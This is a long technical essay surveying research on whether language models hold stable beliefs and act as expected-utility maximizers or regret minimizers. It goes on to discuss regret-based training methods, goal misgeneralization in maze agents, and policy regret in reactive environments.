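A model can fail the first condition even if a single belief guides its choices. Suppose it believes one patient has a 26% chance of disease and another a 34% chance, but reports 30% for both. If it diagnoses the second patient more readily, its choice carries information that its report leaves out. Such failures are therefore evidence that the reported number doesn't fully describe the model's belief, but not that the model lacks one.

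Passing wouldn't rule out the regret model either. Some Bayesian learners with noisy responses are also no-regret learners, and they would meet both conditions.

The study also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's overall chance of disease should equal the average of the chances for each possible value of an unknown attribute, weighted by how likely each value is. The language models typically violated this rule by much more than a standard statistical model did. Language models that did well on the tests of choice did not necessarily do well on this test.

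### One inferred belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat every answer, including a stated probability, as a noisy sign of a model's hidden belief. They gave each of nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two experimental conditions in a social-science study will have the higher average result.

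Three prompts asked how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20%. The second offered a bet that won 4 points if the event occurred and lost 1 if it didn't. The third penalized a missed event four times as heavily as a false alarm. An agent that maximizes expected points should act in the same cases under all three.

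For each case, Smolin and Wilder inferred one number z between 0 and 1 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. In their main model, the probability of taking an action follows

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β · ln(z/(1 − z))

with β above zero, so a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The values of α and β may differ between prompts, but the belief z must be the same for all of them.

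This worked well for capable models. In held-out cases, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95, meaning they ordered pairs of answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance. Less capable models scored much lower, and results generally improved with capability. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the results.

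For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This agrees with Yamin and colleagues' finding that the failures in their strongest models were small. Predictions for the most capable models also stayed accurate when the researchers fitted the equation to two domains and tested it on the third, or fitted it to two ways of describing the stakes and tested it on the remaining one.

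Describing the decision as a bet often raised the probability that weaker models needed before acting. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models, and GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds came closest to those the prompts implied.

The results support the claim that a capable model has a fairly stable belief about a case and that this belief guides its choices. But some of the trend with capability may come from accuracy alone. A model that used a separate method for each of the 16 prompts would still give consistent answers if every method estimated the same event well. This possibility makes little difference for predicting behavior, but it matters if "belief" is supposed to describe something inside the model.

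The study leaves two other parts of the expected-utility model untested. Each case is a single decision, a limit that Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, so the study doesn't show how beliefs change over many rounds with feedback, the setting in which Park and colleagues measured regret. The prompts also supplied the stakes in 12 of the 13 decisions. A model that follows those instructions well can use a utility function someone gives it, but it may not have one of its own.

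A further experiment makes it less clear what holds the belief. The researchers had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and, after each piece of reasoning, asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Two copies of a model with the same evidence can therefore reach different beliefs, whereas an ideal Bayesian's prior and evidence would determine its belief.

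### Errors of belief and errors of choice

When a model makes a bad decision, it may have misjudged the probabilities or failed to act on them. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* separates the two by giving models problems in which the correct probability and the costs are known. The total loss compared with the best action then splits into two parts:

total loss = loss from acting on the stated belief + further loss from the action actually chosen

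Suppose the true chance of illness is 30%, a false alarm has a loss of 4 and a missed illness has a loss of 6. Ruling out illness has an expected loss of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. A model that states a 50% chance should diagnose illness, so its belief adds 1 to the expected loss. If it rules out illness anyway, the second part, from not acting on its stated belief, is −1 and the total added loss is zero. A test of final decisions alone would not detect these two errors because they cancel out.

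On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort had no losses from either their beliefs or their choices. With more variables in the data, these models lost mainly through inaccurate beliefs. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large losses from its choices even on simple problems. When the researchers gave it the probability, it still picked the better action only 87% to 90% of the time, whereas at medium effort it did so reliably. The same model can therefore be close to an expected-utility maximizer or clearly not one, depending on how much it reasons before choosing.

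The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on each skill separately. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's beliefs but often improved its decisions much less. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but hardly changed its stated beliefs. The researchers suspect that the model learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Good choices are therefore not enough to show that a model forms accurate probabilities it can report.

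### What utility function the choices reveal

If nobody tells a model how bad each kind of mistake is, its choices may show how heavily it weighs each one. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, estimated these weights in the same four medical tasks. They took each model's stated probabilities and found the relative weights on a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explained its decisions. They then counted how often the model chose the action that was best under its stated probability and those weights.

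| Model | Using costs the model reported | Using costs fitted to its choices | Fitted costs, after supplying its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs explained choices much better than the costs the models reported. For GPT-5 at minimal effort, the reported costs matched the model's choices less than a third of the time, the rate expected from picking one of the three actions at random.

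The middle column may overstate how coherent the models are, because some deferred on almost every case in some tasks. If a model defers 80% of the time, a cost function that assigns zero cost to deferral will match 80% of its choices, even if the other 20% follow no pattern.

The nearly perfect coherence in the last column may be misleading, because supplying the probability also changed the fitted costs. The models became more decisive, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Information about a patient should change an expected-utility maximizer's probability but not its costs. The researchers tested this by predicting how much a model's decisions would improve if it learned the true probabilities and its costs stayed the same. These predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvements (−0.26). When the researchers instead used the costs fitted after the prompt, the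 correlation was 0.75.

When a model was told which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved toward the requested ones, but some stopped short or overshot, and a minority moved the wrong way. These models are older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's study, so newer models may follow such instructions better. The results still give little support to the idea that a fixed utility function explains these models' medical choices.

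### Training models to be coherent

Developers can also train a language model to fit expected-utility maximization more closely. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft project, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues did this with six small Gemma and Qwen models. They built cases from 20 public datasets and first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. They then added costs and asked for both a probability and a decision.

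One case is deciding whether to support a student who may drop out. The penalty is 100 for giving unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to help a student who then drops out. Offering support is best whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9%. The penalties should affect the decision but not the estimated chance of dropping out.

Before training, the models made two kinds of error. When they had to answer without first reasoning in writing, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they stated in the same response. Their probabilities also shifted by about 16 to 24 percentage points when the costs appeared, after allowing for random variation between samples. Larger models were barely better at applying the costs.

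The researchers then trained each model on its own original probability, paired with the action that was best given that probability. They never used the true outcomes as targets, so the training taught coherence rather than accuracy. Training the models to answer directly reduced the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. Decision errors also fell for every model, and the gains mostly carried over to datasets that weren't used in training.

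The models had more trouble with new ways of describing the stakes. When training left out a whole type of description, such as bets and trades, the directly trained models still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. Training the models to write out the calculation worked better on familiar descriptions, where the three best models made errors in fewer than 2% of cases. But on unfamiliar types, three of the six models did worse than they had when told to reason step by step before training.

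Untrained models also often failed to tell whether a cost they needed was missing. When answering directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was missing, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training for this task, the smallest Gemma model was right in 85% of cases and the other models in at least 93%.

These results suggest that applying a utility function is partly a learned skill, and that small models learn it more easily for particular formats than in general. The prompt still supplied the utility function each time.

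### Posterior samplers instead of maximizers

In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) proposes a position between the two models. Kang argues that language models are better described as posterior samplers, because they generate actions by random sampling and so are not expected-utility maximizers. A posterior sampler draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its updated beliefs and plays a best response as if that hypothesis were certain.

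Suppose an agent gives a 70% probability to one opponent strategy and 30% to another. A maximizer looks for the plan with the highest expected payoff. A posterior sampler plays the best response to the first strategy 70% of the time and to the second 30% of the time.

Kang bounds the loss from sampling. If the hypotheses have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sampler's expected payoff falls short of the maximizer's by at most

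D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

D is the chance that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs differ. It limits the loss because the real opponent can be treated as the second draw. The agent loses at most 1 when the draws differ and nothing when they agree, because it has then chosen a best response to the real opponent. For probabilities of 70% and 30%, D is 0.42. Once the agent is 99% sure of the opponent's strategy, D is about 0.02, so the sampler becomes nearly optimal as it learns.

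From this, Kang derives a theorem about infinitely repeated games. Players of this kind eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Kang also proves a version for players who don't know the payoffs at first and see only their own noisy results. The main theorem assumes the following:

- Every player sees all past actions and knows the payoffs.
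- At least one player has a fixed action that earns no less than a certain minimum when the others best-respond to it. The minimum is what the player could still earn if the others tried to hold its payoff down.
- Each player's prior gives positive probability to everything that can actually happen.
- Each player considers a finite menu of opponent strategies that includes the true one, and play eventually reveals which it is, or at least narrows it down to strategies that call for the same response.

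The second assumption excludes games like matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where no-regret play and exact best responses differ most. The last two assumptions exclude misspecification, so the theorem doesn't address the main complaint against Bayesian agents.

Kang tested the idea by having Qwen 3.5-27B play against copies of itself in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about marketing promotions. Of the three versions of the agent, one was the plain model, one predicted the opponent's next move and then responded to it, and one used posterior sampling.

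The theory predicts that the one-step predictor will often reach an equilibrium of the single-round game but usually fail to sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this agent defects because defecting scores higher whatever move it predicts from its opponent. The posterior sampler compares whole strategies, so it can consider that the opponent may later punish it for defecting. Kang reports that the simulations confirmed these predictions.

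However, Kang added posterior sampling to the model as a scaffold. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a short menu. The procedure then simulated several possible replies and selected the one with the highest payoff. The menus contained only deterministic strategies, so one unexpected move was enough to rule out a wrong strategy. The experiment shows that a language model can work as part of a posterior sampler, but not that it behaves like one without the scaffold.

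Kang cites Yamin and colleagues' medical tests as evidence that language models don't maximize expected utility. But those tests show that the models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their choices, and a maximizer that reported its beliefs imprecisely would fail them too.

Smolin and Wilder's data allow a more direct comparison. Suppose an agent thinks an event has a 50% chance and can take a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. A maximizer always takes the bet. An agent that samples an outcome from its belief and acts as if that outcome were certain takes it half the time. This second agent's threshold, the belief at which it acts half the time, is 50% whatever the stakes. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds instead moved with the stakes and were close to a maximizer's.

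Sampling could still happen earlier, while the model reasons. About half of the variation in stated probabilities came from the reasoning the model happened to generate before stating them. A model might therefore form an opinion partly by chance and then act on it almost optimally. That would resemble Kang's procedure, except that the model would draw a probability instead of a single hypothesis to treat as certain.

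## Whether the regret minimizer is the training process or the trained policy

The tests on language models in the last two sections mostly used models whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed. The process that sets those weights is also a learner with a loss to minimize, and there are regret bounds for it. But a bound for the training process doesn't imply one for the model it produces.

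### Learning in the weights and learning in context

During training, an optimizer changes the weights after each batch of data. Its "actions" are settings of the weights, and its loss is the training loss. Once a company releases the model, the weights usually stay fixed, and the model adapts only to what is in its context window. Fixed weights define a single policy, a rule that maps a history to an action or a probability for each action. This policy can still learn, just as Hedge is a fixed rule but behaves differently after rain than after dry weather.

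Claims about what an AI agent will do after release usually concern the trained policy. Park and colleagues measured the regret of one such policy, GPT-4, by putting past losses into its prompt. If a company keeps training a system on its own interactions, the agent is the policy and the optimizer together, and we would need a regret bound for the combination.

A model also loses what it learns in context when the context ends. Suppose a model ran Hedge perfectly but started over every 100 rounds. With two actions, its regret bound would be about 5.9 per session, or 589 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 59 for a model that never restarted. However, the restarted model's bound is relative to the best action in each session, which is a stricter benchmark than the best single action overall.

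### A regret bound for gradient descent

Online gradient descent moves the weights θ a small step in the direction that most reduces the current loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss Lₜ at the current weights, and η is the learning rate. The optimizer's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed weights θ*.

The proof follows the squared distance between θₜ and θ*. Each step changes this distance by −2η gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) + η²|gₜ|². If the loss is convex in the weights, then gₜ·(θₜ − θ*) is at least Lₜ(θₜ) − Lₜ(θ*), so a step on which the optimizer does much worse than θ* also brings it closer to θ*. The squared distance can't fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. If the weights start within a distance D of θ* and no gradient is longer than G, adding up the steps gives

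regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2

Setting η to D/(G√T) makes the bound DG√T. If D and G are both 1, the bound is 100 for 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step.

*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to language models. Its method divides the training data into sources, such as coding and mathematics. At each step, the method estimates the loss on each source, adds a bonus for sources it hasn't sampled recently, and trains on the source with the highest total. The paper compares the method's loss on whichever source is currently worst with the lowest loss that any fixed weights could achieve on their own worst source.

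The gradient steps alone can have regret of order √T. But the method must also track how the losses on other sources change as the weights move, so it needs a lower learning rate. The combined regret is of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of sources. Halving the average regret then takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with 4 times for √T.

Zang and colleagues assume that the losses are convex in the weights, which is false for neural networks. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights and the right output equals the input, the network is perfect when both weights are 1 and when both are −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and the output is always 0, so the loss is higher than at either end, which is impossible for a convex loss. They report better performance on the worst sources in their experiments,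 but this doesn't establish the bound for the networks they trained.

### From training regret to expected performance

If the convex bound did hold, a standard result (Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, 2004) would turn it into a bound on expected loss on new data. The weights at step t depend only on earlier examples, so if the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights' expected loss on example t equals their expected loss on any new example. Averaging over the steps shows that if we pick one of the T weight settings at random, its expected loss on new data exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most the regret bound divided by T, or 0.01 in the example above. With a convex loss, the average of all the weight settings has the same guarantee.

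This describes how well the trained policy does on average on data from the same distribution, but it doesn't bound the policy's regret on other sequences. Suppose every training example is a toss of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, and the model earns a point for each correct guess. Training can succeed completely by producing a policy that always guesses heads. If the model later faces a coin that lands tails 70% of the time, the optimizer is no longer running to correct the policy, so the model falls about 400 points behind the best fixed guess over 1,000 tosses.

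If the training coins had varied, a policy that learned from the tosses in its context would have scored higher than one that always guessed heads. The kind of learner the policy becomes therefore depends on the tasks and what the training objective rewards.

### Maximizing average return produces a Bayesian

In meta-learning, developers train a network with memory on many short tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it learns how to learn. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) argues that the best policy for this training acts like a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training tasks.

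Suppose each training episode uses a new coin, whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Consider all the episodes that begin with two heads and a tail. Bayes's rule gives the mix of coins in those episodes, and 60% of their next tosses land heads. The policy that scores best on average must therefore guess heads after this history. The same reasoning applies to every history that can occur in training, so the best policy makes the same choices as an expected-utility maximizer with the right prior, though it doesn't have to calculate any probabilities.

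In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues tested this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on prediction and bandit problems simple enough that they could calculate the Bayesian solution. The networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian agents, and their internal states were similar in that each could approximately simulate the other.

This is good evidence for the expected-utility model of agents trained this way, but the resulting policy can have high regret. On the random coins, the best policy guesses whichever side has come up more often, so it loses every round to an opponent who can predict it. Training doesn't reward the policy for randomizing, because the coins don't react to its guesses.

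The argument also applies only to the best policy for the training distribution, and training gives little information about rare histories. With these coins, a particular alternating sequence of 20 tosses occurs about once in 3.9 million episodes. A network's behavior after such a sequence may depend more on how it generalizes than on the prior. For language models, nobody can write down the distribution of processes that produced the training text, so we couldn't use that prior to predict a model's choices even if the model were an ideal Bayesian.

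### Choosing environments by regret

If the distribution of tasks stays the same, a policy that minimizes average regret also maximizes average return, because the best possible return in each task doesn't depend on the policy. The two objectives are no longer equivalent when training emphasizes the tasks on which the policy's regret is highest.

In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced a training method called regret-based unsupervised environment design. An adversary keeps looking for environments in which the current policy falls far short of the best possible one, and the policy trains on those. Ideally, this leads to a policy whose expected regret in its worst environment is as small as possible.

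For example, a mouse might be trained in mazes where it has time to search only one place, without seeing where the cheese is. In 95% of these mazes, the cheese is in a nearby corner and worth 1. In the other 5%, it is in a distant room and worth 0.5 because it takes longer to reach.

| Policy | Average return in training | Regret, cheese in corner | Regret, cheese in distant room |
|---|---|---|---|
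| Always search the corner | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always search the distant room | 0.025 | 1 | 0 |
| Search the corner two thirds of the time | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Maximizing average return selects the policy that always searches the corner, while minimizing the largest regret selects the one that randomizes, which lowers the average training return by about 0.31. If the mouse is later placed where the cheese is always in the distant room, the first policy gets a return of zero and the randomizing policy gets about 0.17.

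As Wald's theorem implies, the randomizing policy still maximizes expected return for some prior. That prior puts the cheese in the corner a third of the time, the same mixture the adversary uses to train the mouse. But as in the umbrella problem, the fitted prior depends on the payoffs and doesn't explain how the agent randomizes.

### Regret and goal misgeneralization

The two objectives can also lead to different policies when the mouse sees the whole maze. Going straight to the cheese is then best in every maze, so a perfect optimizer would find that policy under either objective, but real training is usually imperfect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that this imperfection matters when a second goal usually calls for the same behavior as the intended one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable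 in new situations but acts as if pursuing that second goal.

Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns 0.99 on average, while a mouse that goes to the cheese earns 1. If training can stop within 0.01 of the best average return, it may produce either mouse. In mazes where the cheese is never in the corner, the mouse that always runs to the corner earns nothing.

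Its regret in those mazes is 1, so it is far from minimizing worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within 0.01 of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within 0.01 of the best return on every mixture of the mazes. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how much regret the adversary fails to find. If the mouse can't see everything, the guarantee must also allow for the regret that no policy can avoid, such as the 0.33 in the table.

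Training for the highest worst-case return would not work as well. If some mazes contain no reachable cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so the objective doesn't reward doing well in the others. Regret in an impossible maze is zero for every policy, so an adversary that maximizes regret selects mazes where the agent could do better instead.

The researchers tested this in three kinds of maze. In one the cheese was usually in the corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and in the third the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. They varied the share of training mazes in which the intended goal and the other goal required different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

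With ordinary random sampling, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key mazes until this share reached about 10%. In the dish mazes, a share of 1% was enough to prevent the problem. Regret-based methods usually needed fewer such mazes. The best one combined an adversary that edited mazes with a program that calculated the highest possible return, and it prevented the problem in all three environments even when the share was one in 100,000.

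Developers usually can't calculate the best possible return. When the adversary instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in a maze, it did worse than random sampling in the key mazes. The agent had rarely done well in the unusual key mazes, so its estimated regret there was too low and the adversary chose other mazes. If no training maze separated the two goals, the editing method worked only when its edits could create one that did. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the rare mazes, which is where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake.

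This kind of training makes the policy perform robustly within a chosen set of environments, but it doesn't by itself make the policy a no-regret learner. For that, the set would have to include every sequence of payoffs, and regret would have to be measured against the best fixed action.

### Training on regret over sequences

Park and colleagues propose an objective of this kind, called the regret-loss. Its ideal form is the model's highest regret on any sequence of bounded losses. Since this is hard to compute, they draw a batch of random sequences and give more weight to those with higher regret, for example in proportion to e^(k × regret). With k = 1, a sequence with a regret of 10 counts about 148 times as much as one with a regret of 5. As k and the batch size grow, the objective approaches its ideal form. If training finds the minimum, the model's worst-case regret comes close to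 the lowest its architecture allows.

It is possible to say exactly what training should find for a much simpler model with a single layer of linear attention. This layer adds up terms from past rounds, where each term is a transformed loss multiplied by a weight that may depend on that loss. The batch contains one sequence, so no sequence gets extra weight, and the objective is the average squared regret.

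The training losses are random draws centered on zero, so past losses don't help predict future ones, and every policy has the same average regret. But some sequences happen to favor one choice strongly, and a policy can reduce its largest regrets by leaning toward whatever has done well so far. The squared objective rewards this because squaring gives large regrets more weight.

The theorem is that at the best setting, the attention weights no longer depend on the losses, and the output is a negative multiple of the sum of past losses. Projecting this output onto the allowed choices gives follow-the-regularized-leader, a no-regret algorithm that nobody programmed into the weights. It minimizes total past loss plus a penalty for extreme choices. The policy therefore has a regret guarantee on every bounded sequence of losses, although the training losses were random.

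In this theorem the choices are points in a ball, not probabilities of actions. Park and Ozdaglar study the version with probabilities, where follow-the-regularized-leader with an entropy penalty is Hedge. They prove that Hedge with a learning rate of about 1/√T is a stationary point of the training objective, meaning the gradient there is zero. They don't prove that it is the best setting or that training will reach it.

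In a small test with three actions and 20 rounds, training from random starting weights did produce a model close to Hedge. On average, matching Hedge would require moving only 2.7% of the probability between actions. Park and colleagues also trained larger transformers on their regret-loss, and these had low regret on the two sequences where GPT-4 did not. But GPT-4 had lower regret than the trained transformers in repeated games with random payoffs.

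### Post-training language models on low-regret runs

Applying the regret-loss to a language model is harder, because the model reaches its decisions by sampling text. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler procedure. The model plays several runs of the same decision problem, writing out its reasoning. The researchers keep the runs with the lowest regret, train the model to imitate them, and repeat.

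They trained Gemma-2-9b-it on 25-round problems with three actions, then tested it for 50 rounds with payoffs for all actions shown after each round.

| Payoffs | Average regret, before and after | Largest regret, before and after | Largest regret of follow-the-regularized-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 20.6, 20.5 | 137, 93 | 50 |
| Uniform | 28.5, 12.1 | 227, 122 | 55 |
| Sine trend | 18.0, 13.3 | 187, 140 | 54 |

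Training clearly helped, but Gemma's worst runs still had about twice as much regret as the standard algorithm's, or more. The worst runs are the more important comparison because a no-regret claim concerns the worst sequence. GPT-4o mini improved less on average, but after training, its largest regret over 25 rounds was close to the algorithm's on two of the three kinds of payoffs.

The results were less clear when the models saw only the payoffs of their own actions. Qwen3-8B's fitted exponent for regret growth over 100 rounds fell from 0.69 to 0.59, but a comparison of the final regrets before and after training gave a p-value of 0.28. In one test with three actions and payoffs that drifted over time, GPT-4o mini's exponent fell from 0.96 to 0.91, but the share of runs in which it never chose the best action near the end rose from 18% to 22%.

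It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using regret. If several runs face the same payoffs, the best fixed action earns the same amount in each, so the run with the lowest regret is also the one with the highest total payoff. Park and colleagues contrast their method with post-training that rewards a correct answer to a single mathematics problem, which gives a model no practice at exploring over many rounds. That contrast seems right, but the improvement may come more from scoring whole sequences of decisions than from scoring them by regret instead of total payoff.

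Their theorem for a one-layer model assumes unlimited runs, so that the model learns to imitate the choice that turns out best over all T rounds. The model's input covers only the rounds so far, and its best prediction of that choice is roughly proportional to the sum of past rewards, which again gives follow-the-regularized-leader. As in the earlier theorem about text that names the best action, a model that only learns to predict a hidden answer ends up with a no-regret policy.

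The language-model experiments were short and mostly synthetic, and a guarantee for a one-layer model doesn't apply to Gemma or GPT-4o mini. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* uses "regret" in a different sense, to model how people compare a model's behavior with the alternatives.

### Training for low swap regret

In July 2026, Park and Ozdaglar extended the regret-loss to swap regret. Swap regret is what an agent would have gained from the best rule σ that replaces each action with some action, possibly the same one, every time the agent took it:

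Swap regret = max_σ Σₜ [u(σ(aₜ), sₜ) − u(aₜ, sₜ)]

The two friends who alternated between a café and a park without picking up the free dollar had negative external regret, but each had a swap regret of 1 per day.

The training objective copies a construction by Blum and Mansour. The construction runs one external-regret algorithm for each action, and each algorithm outputs probabilities for what to play in place of its action. The agent plays the action probabilities that these replacements leave unchanged. Each algorithm receives the losses multiplied by the probability that the agent plays its action. The agent's swap regret is at most the sum of the algorithms' external regrets.

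Park and Ozdaglar build a network with one attention head per action and a final step that computes a stationary distribution. They prove that a parameter setting in which every head runs Hedge is a stationary point of the swap-regret objective. As before, they don't prove that training finds this setting.

They then ran trained networks against each other in 20 rounds of a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors. The most a player could gain on average by replacing one action with another was 0.063 per round, compared with 0.111 if both players chose uniformly at random and 0.062 for the original algorithm. To get this result, the researchers tripled the learned attention weights after training, because losses were smaller in play than in training. Without this adjustment, the gain was 0.097. The network's design already contains most of the Blum–Mansour construction, so training had to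 find only the behavior of each head.

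## When the agent's actions change its environment

External and swap regret both compare an agent with alternatives on the payoffs it actually faced. When customers, rivals or fish stocks react to the agent's behavior, an alternative's calculated total may be one that no policy could have earned.

### An agent with no regret that lowers its own payoffs

Suppose someone fishes the same lake for 100 rounds. In each round, they can limit their catch for a payoff of 0.6 or take as many fish as possible for a payoff of 0.8. Taking as many as possible lowers both payoffs in the next round by 0.5.

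A boat that always grabs earns 0.8 in the first round and 0.3 in each of the other 99, for a total of 30.5. If we hold the lake's state in each round fixed, restraint would have earned 0.6 in the first round and 0.1 in each of the others, for a total of 10.5. Grabbing was therefore the best fixed action, so the boat has no external regret.

A boat that always shows restraint earns 60. The lake was full in every round, so by the same method grabbing would have earned 100 × 0.8 = 80. This boat has an external regret of 20, although it earned almost twice as much as the other boat. No boat could have earned 80, because the first grab would have lowered the next round's payoffs.

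Policy regret compares the boat with what a different policy would really have earned, including the effect on the lake.

| Policy | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always grab | 30.5 | 0 | 29.5 |
| Hedge | 34.9 | 3.0 | 25.1 |
| Always show restraint | 60 | 20 | 0 |

In its row, Hedge uses its standard learning rate for 100 rounds and is assumed to learn both payoffs after each round. Grabbing always pays 0.2 more than restraint in the same round, so Hedge moves toward it and grabs about 85 times on average.

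In this game, no agent can keep both external regret and policy regret low for long. Each round of restraint adds 0.2 to external regret, so an agent with vanishing external regret must grab in nearly every round. But each grab before the last round gains 0.2 and then loses 0.5, so the agent's policy regret grows. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) asks whether low policy regret implies low external regret, and the lake game is a counterexample.

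An expected-utility maximizer that knows how the lake works shows restraint for 99 rounds, grabs in the last one and earns 60.2. If it is instead certain that its catches don't affect the lake, it grabs in every round. The expected-utility model therefore handles the environment's reactions correctly only if the agent's hypotheses include them.

### Defining policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, let the payoff in round t depend on every action so far. Written with payoffs instead of their losses, it is uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ). External regret changes only the current action in each round:

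External regret = maxₐ E Σₜ [uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)]

Policy regret changes the whole history:

Policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a, …, a) − E Σₜ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Here E is the average over the agent's random choices. The comparator class in this version contains only the fixed actions, but the same definition works for any set of action sequences. If the payoffs don't depend on earlier actions, the two formulas are equal.

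Arora and colleagues point out that an agent can lower its external regret by earning more or by making the alternatives worse. Suppose that after a certain action, every action pays zero in the next round. An agent that keeps taking that action earns nothing from the next round on, but its regret stops growing because any fixed action would also earn nothing on the same payoffs.

Policy regret is harder to measure than external regret. An observer can calculate external regret from a record of what both actions would have yielded in each round. But if the boat always grabbed, the record doesn't show that restraint would have yielded 0.6 in every round from a full lake. To find that out, the observer needs a model of the lake or a way to run the 100 rounds again.

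### Opponents with long and short memories

Hedge guarantees sublinear external regret against every opponent, but Arora and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent that can remember everything.

The proof needs the opponent to react only once. The opponent first works out which action the agent is most likely to take in round 1. With two actions, the agent takes that one with probability at least one half. Every later payoff is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't, whatever it does afterward. Over 10,000 rounds, the agent loses at least about 5,000 points on average compared with always taking the other action. Its external regret is zero because both actions give the same payoff in any given round.

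Even if the opponent reacted to the wrong first move by lowering all later payoffs by only 0.01, the agent would have a policy regret of about 0.005 per round, however long the game lasted. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2010) argued that ordinary regret minimization can lead to unrealistic behavior because it ignores opponents' reactions, and that correcting the definition leaves no guarantee that an agent can reach zero average regret. The published version, *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), reports that reaching zero average regret is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive. This doesn't contradict Hedge's bound, which leaves reactions out of the comparison. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives similar results for an agent trying to learn to cooperate with a partner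 who is also adapting.

Standard algorithms can also fail against less artificial opponents. Suppose an opponent runs its own copy of Exp3 on the agent's history and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that the copy would take it. If the agent also uses Exp3, its probabilities approach an even split, so with two actions it loses about half a point per round. An agent that always took the same action would lose very little, because the opponent's copy would learn to avoid that action, which would push the action's loss toward zero.

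Arora and colleagues recover a guarantee by limiting the opponent's memory. An opponent has memory m if the payoff depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The lake has a memory of 1. Any algorithm with low external regret can then be adapted as follows:

1. Divide the game into batches of τ rounds, where τ is larger than m.
2. Let the algorithm pick one action per batch and repeat it for the whole batch.
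3. Report the average payoff to the algorithm as if the batch had been a single round.

Only the first m rounds of a batch still depend on the previous batch's action. In batches of 25 rounds, the boat would average 0.58 or 0.60 from restraint and 0.30 or 0.32 from grabbing, depending on its action in the previous batch, so the algorithm's feedback now favors restraint.

If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the batched version's policy regret is at most

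τ · R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the algorithm's own regret, scaled up to full batches. The second term covers the m affected rounds in each batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. If R(J) grows as J^q, the best batch size gives a policy regret of order T^(1/(2 − q)). For Exp3, q is 1/2, so policy regret grows as T^(2/3), and halving the average regret per round takes about 8 times as many rounds. The algorithm doesn't need to know m, but the bound grows with m.

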